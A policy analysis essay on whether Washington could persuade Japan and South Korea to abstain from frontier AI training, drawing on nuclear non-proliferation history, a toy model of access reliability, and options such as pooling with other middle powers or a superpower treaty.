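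The comparison holds reasonably well on visibility and on America's ability to supply a substitute. It is weak on economic cost and fails on latency, which weakens the argument because latency was a large part of why Japan could tolerate nuclear restraint.

### Can Washington do it again?

If anything, the United States can put more pressure on Japan and South Korea now than it could in the 1970s. At that time, South Korea could discuss reactors with French companies. Today both countries have ordered or plan to buy Nvidia processors, and no other supplier could easily replace Nvidia, except perhaps a Chinese one. The United States also controls the equipment in their chip factories and the AI models their companies use.

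American protection is less convincing than it was. The cut to military exercises with South Korea in August 2026 and the suspension of two AI models in June both came without any sign of consultation. They make it harder to believe in a bargain where an ally gives something up in return for Washington's promise to be reliable. The ally would need to trust both American protection and American AI access, and the same president could withdraw both.

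American companies also compete in the market their government would be asking allies to leave. During the Cold War, Washington was not trying to sell nuclear weapons. If it asked Japan and South Korea to stop building frontier models today, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would gain customers, and politicians in Tokyo and Seoul would notice. A safety argument would be hard to believe while those companies kept training larger models.

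Commercial interest can also help allies, because American developers want foreign customers and would lobby against cutting them off. Nvidia wants many buyers, so it might also oppose a limit on allied clusters, or at least insist that allies still be able to buy chips to run models. But Anthropic's wish to keep its customers didn't prevent the suspension in June 2026.

It isn't clear that Washington wants allies to abstain. So far it has mainly tried to keep them in an American supply chain and stop technology from leaking to China. In November 2026 Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of the Pax Silica initiative, which commits its members to do more to protect sensitive AI technology and will set up working groups (박, 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*). *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists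 ten signatories. The working groups could one day discuss a limit on training, but the declaration aims to keep the technology from adversaries.

There is also some evidence that Washington would resist allied projects outside its control. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint model built by Japan, South Korea and Europe. Nobody has confirmed that the letter was sent.

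The United States could probably stop Japan or South Korea from reaching the AI frontier if it tried hard enough. But to persuade them to promise not to try, and to keep that promise under later governments, it would have to be more reliable than it has been lately.

### How reliable would access have to be?

A simple example with invented numbers shows why reliability matters. Suppose access to American models is worth 100 to an ally over the life of an agreement. If Washington cuts it off, an ally with its own programme can fall back on domestic models worth 50, while an ally without one gets nothing. The programme costs 10 whether or not the ally needs it. Let *p* be the probability that access lasts.

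- Abstaining is worth 100*p*.
- Building is worth 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*) − 10.

The domestic programme works as insurance, costing 10 and returning 50 if access fails. Its expected return is 50(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that access holds, so abstaining is better when *p* is above 0.8. If Washington also imposes a penalty of 15 on any ally that builds, the total cost rises to 25 and the threshold falls to 0.5.

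The ally gets access with the same probability in both cases, so the value of access cancels out, and better American models do not make abstention more attractive in this example. The decision depends only on the reliability of access, the value of the fallback and the cost of having one.

| Change to the example | Abstaining pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Washington imposes a penalty of 15 on building | 0.5 |
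| The programme costs 2 instead of 10 | 0.96 |
| The domestic fallback is worth only 25 | 0.6 |
| An abstaining ally keeps an older model worth 30 | 0.5 |

The low-cost case may be the most realistic. South Korea's frontier programme, including the private money one lawmaker described, comes to about $12 billion, well under 1% of the country's annual GDP. If AI becomes as important as its developers expect, a decent fallback could easily be worth far more than five times that amount.

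A fallback model may be a better way to lower the threshold than a penalty, as the last row shows. If an abstaining ally can keep an older American model, or download an open Chinese one that it trusts, its own programme adds only 20 to what it would have after a cut-off. This lowers the threshold as much as the penalty does, without a threat. If the fallback model were worth 40 or more, abstaining would be at least as good as building, no matter how unreliable the United States was.

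Even the lower thresholds are hard to meet over a long period. For access to have an 80% chance of lasting ten years, the annual chance of losing it can be no more than about 2.2%, or about 6.7% for a 50% chance. The 18-day suspension of June 2026 would hardly count as a loss by this measure, but it made a permanent cut-off easier to imagine.

The example leaves out many factors, some of which could reverse the answer. Building might make access more reliable, because Washington may treat an ally more carefully if it has an alternative. Suppose access would last with probability 0.85 if the ally abstained and 0.95 if it built. Abstaining would be worth 85 and building 87.5, even though 0.85 is above the original threshold. Washington might instead punish a builder by making access less reliable, which would favour abstention.

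A penalty can also backfire. It would deter an ally that thinks *p* is 0.7 from building. But if the threat convinced the ally that Washington was unreliable, and its estimate fell to 0.45, it would build despite the penalty. South Korea reacted in both ways at different times in the 1970s.

The example also assumes that a government is indifferent to risk. Losing AI during a war would be much worse than losing it in peacetime, so a cautious government would want a higher probability than the table gives. On the other hand, the fallback might be worthless against an enemy with a newer model. The example also leaves out the value of safety. A government that feared a catastrophe from frontier AI might forgo it even at a loss, provided that the leading developers were stopping too. More elaborate models, such as the weighted index of data, computing, models and other factors in *Sovereign AI*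 (2025), need even more numbers that nobody has.

### The alternatives to abstaining

Japan and South Korea would compare any offer with what they could do without it. Most proposals for them and other middle powers involve staying close to the United States while keeping some domestic capacity, pooling resources with each other, or seeking a treaty that binds the superpowers.

#### Alignment with some domestic capacity

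Both countries are roughly doing this already. Chatham House describes Japan as hedging by using American chips, cloud services and frontier models while building Japanese-language models for government services. Kim (2026), in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, argues that South Korea can connect American innovation with real-world use through its chips and factories. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes South Korea as less aligned, a "swing state" that delays commitments and chooses where to align.

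Supporters of alignment want its terms in writing. Chatham House recommends bilateral agreements that specify access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggests "compute-for-access", where a country builds data centres to run American models and gets at least the same access as American customers. This would suit an ally that had agreed to stop frontier training, since it could offer the GPUs it had bought for that training.

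Forethought goes further and proposes that allies threaten to side with China, and to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment, if Washington denies them frontier AI, though it concedes that this is far outside current politics. The threat is especially hard to believe from Japan, given its quarrel with Beijing, and only a little easier from South Korea, which needs American troops to deter North Korea, an ally of China.

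Critics doubt that alignment can provide security. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sees merit in alignment but warns that it does not guarantee access to the most advanced systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Britain, which can buy computing power, national models and the ability to test foreign ones, but not continued access to the most advanced American models.

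Leicht also argues against the domestic half of this strategy. If Washington locks down frontier AI and the technology proves decisive, a model that trails the frontier will not help, and if Washington doesn't lock it down, importing is cheaper. This argument leaves out the cases where a fallback is most useful, such as an interruption of several months or a dispute that affects one supplier. Leicht accepts that trailing models are useful where the frontier doesn't matter or where the data are too sensitive to share. Those uses cover a lot of what ministries, banks and factories need.

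#### Pooling with other middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build frontier models together. A model costs the same to train however many countries use it, so sharing the cost makes sense. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, on a cluster worth about $20.6 billion. Japan's promised support for Noetra and the state's share of South Korea's frontier programme total about $9.7 billion, so a group that included Europe could plausibly afford the cluster.

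Leicht thinks the real cost is about $500 billion over four years. Most of the gap arises because the blueprint's figures cover one training run and one cluster, while Leicht counts everything a laboratory would need to stay competitive, including computing for experiments, salaries high enough to attract researchers from American companies, and some $80 billion to keep the support of voters and host regions. The computing alone would take around three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. South Korea and Japan together plan to buy 37,500 of the newer Rubin GPUs, little more than 1% of that number, though each is more powerful.

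Even Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen, and thinks Japan and South Korea are unlikely to join reliably because they need American security guarantees. This seems right. The coalition would have to withstand American pressure on its members one at a time, and those two would be among the easiest to pressure.

Brookings proposes a smaller project in which countries share large training runs, computing and testing but keep control over their own applications. It suggests starting with Noetra and having participating governments promise to buy the products. That would fit Japan's plans much better than a race to the frontier. Brookings expects Washington to react, perhaps with conditions on GPU exports, and acknowledges that Japan and South Korea have unresolved trust problems over technology. The plan would also need several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than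 the most plausible funds can provide.

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests that middle powers instead pool their control over parts of the chip supply chain, such as Korean memory, Japanese equipment and Dutch lithography machines, to negotiate for access. If that failed, the same coalition could build a model, which would cost far less than $500 billion. But guywj acknowledges that the Netherlands got almost no leverage from ASML's monopoly and that Washington could draw members away one by one.

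This version also allows abstention, since the coalition could offer restraint in training as well as chips in return for guaranteed access. Japan and South Korea would each at least learn what the other had been offered.

Cooperation on AI so far is modest and mostly commercial. The South Korean start-up Upstage agreed in November to work with Canada's Cohere on sovereign AI, according to The Korea Herald's *Upstage teams up with Canada's Cohere for sovereign AI solutions* (2026). Cohere has also been courting the Korean, Japanese and Singaporean governments, according to 장's *코히어 CEO, 韓·日·싱가포르 정부 고위층 잇단 접촉…亞 소버린 AI 공략 가속* (2026). Japan has been offering its own technology to Asian partners because of fears about foreign restrictions, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026).

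#### A treaty that binds the superpowers

A treaty would most directly address the danger behind calls for a limit. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI* that Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, estimates that the United States has 50% of the world's capacity to develop frontier models, China 40% and everyone else 10%. On those figures, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover 90% of that capacity, while one that bound only American allies would cover at most 10%.

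Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Some advocates would start without the superpowers and have a large group of middle powers restrict trade with anyone who kept building it. In *Korea's role is essential in slowing down relentless global race in AI*, Miailhe wants South Korea to lead a coalition on shared safety tests and incident reports, to slow the most dangerous competition without stopping development. Miailhe thinks earlier calls for a pause failed because they included no mechanism for coordinating restraint.

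In *Threading the Needle*, Leicht calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports Leicht's view that middle powers never had much power to restrain frontier developers through domestic regulation, and that trying to do so is now counterproductive. That objection has less force against a treaty that the superpowers want.

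Nuclear history suggests that both the United States and China would have to want a limit on AI. According to Hatz's summary of work by Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of weapons. A tiered AI limit, under which only allies stop, would share some of the Baruch Plan's unfairness. Japan and South Korea might still accept it, as they accepted the NPT, but they accepted the NPT when Moscow was also pressing for non-proliferation. Washington and Beijing have no equivalent agreement on AI.

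Neither ally can produce such a treaty, but they could accept a mild limit now and promise to accept a stricter one if the United States and China also did.

### Terms that each might accept

The terms below are inferences from the two countries' plans and past bargaining. Neither government has proposed them. The terms are based on the assumption that American companies continue to develop frontier AI.

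| Term | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | About 10²⁷ operations per training run, in a Japanese law that Japanese officials enforce | The same number as Japan, with a fixed date for review |
| What it keeps | Noetra's cluster, robot models and further training of American models | Its GPUs, the older national model project and public services built on Korean models |
| Access | Several American suppliers, and the weights of one older general-purpose model held in Japan | The same, plus written reasons for any suspension |
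| Other benefits | Lower payments for American troops, or a smaller investment pledge | Long memory contracts, and progress on submarine fuel or enrichment |
| Likeliest reason to refuse | A Chinese say over Japanese projects | Worse terms than Japan's |

A ceiling of 10²⁷ would do little to restrict South Korea in 2027, or Japan before its new data centre opens in mid-2028. This is the main reason both might accept it. They would be promising not to keep up with the frontier as it advances, which is easier than shutting down something they have built. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would stop most of what both plan to do, so they would be harder to persuade.

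Washington would get a definition, reporting and inspections in place while the clusters were still small, though it might think the deal gave it very little for what it offered. It would also avoid having to bargain later over finished clusters, as it had to with Japan over the reprocessing plant at Tokai. The harder problem is that Washington would want to lower the ceiling as training methods improved, while South Korea, after its experience with missiles, would expect the ceiling to rise.

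Japan would probably care most about who ran the arrangement. Its record on export controls and reprocessing suggests that it would want to administer the limit itself. It would probably also want the United States to consent in advance to listed data centres and to give long notice before withdrawing anything. An American model that Noetra could adapt for robots would be worth more to Japan than a better chatbot, provided factory data stayed in Japan.

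South Korea would ask for more, and on more subjects. Equal treatment with Japan would be the hardest demand to drop, because Seoul has long resented unequal nuclear terms. The government would also need a benefit that people at home could see. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Kim, 2026) describes its promise to give everyone in the country a free chatbot without usage limits, running on Korean models. No president would want to end it under an American agreement. Capping the frontier programme would be easier, especially before the ministry chooses companies in February 2027.

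Japan and South Korea might also ask to help test American models before release. This would be easy to grant, since the safety institutes of both countries already have agreements with OpenAI, according to Prokerala's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). Testing would give them some warning about the models they were about to depend on, though not a veto.
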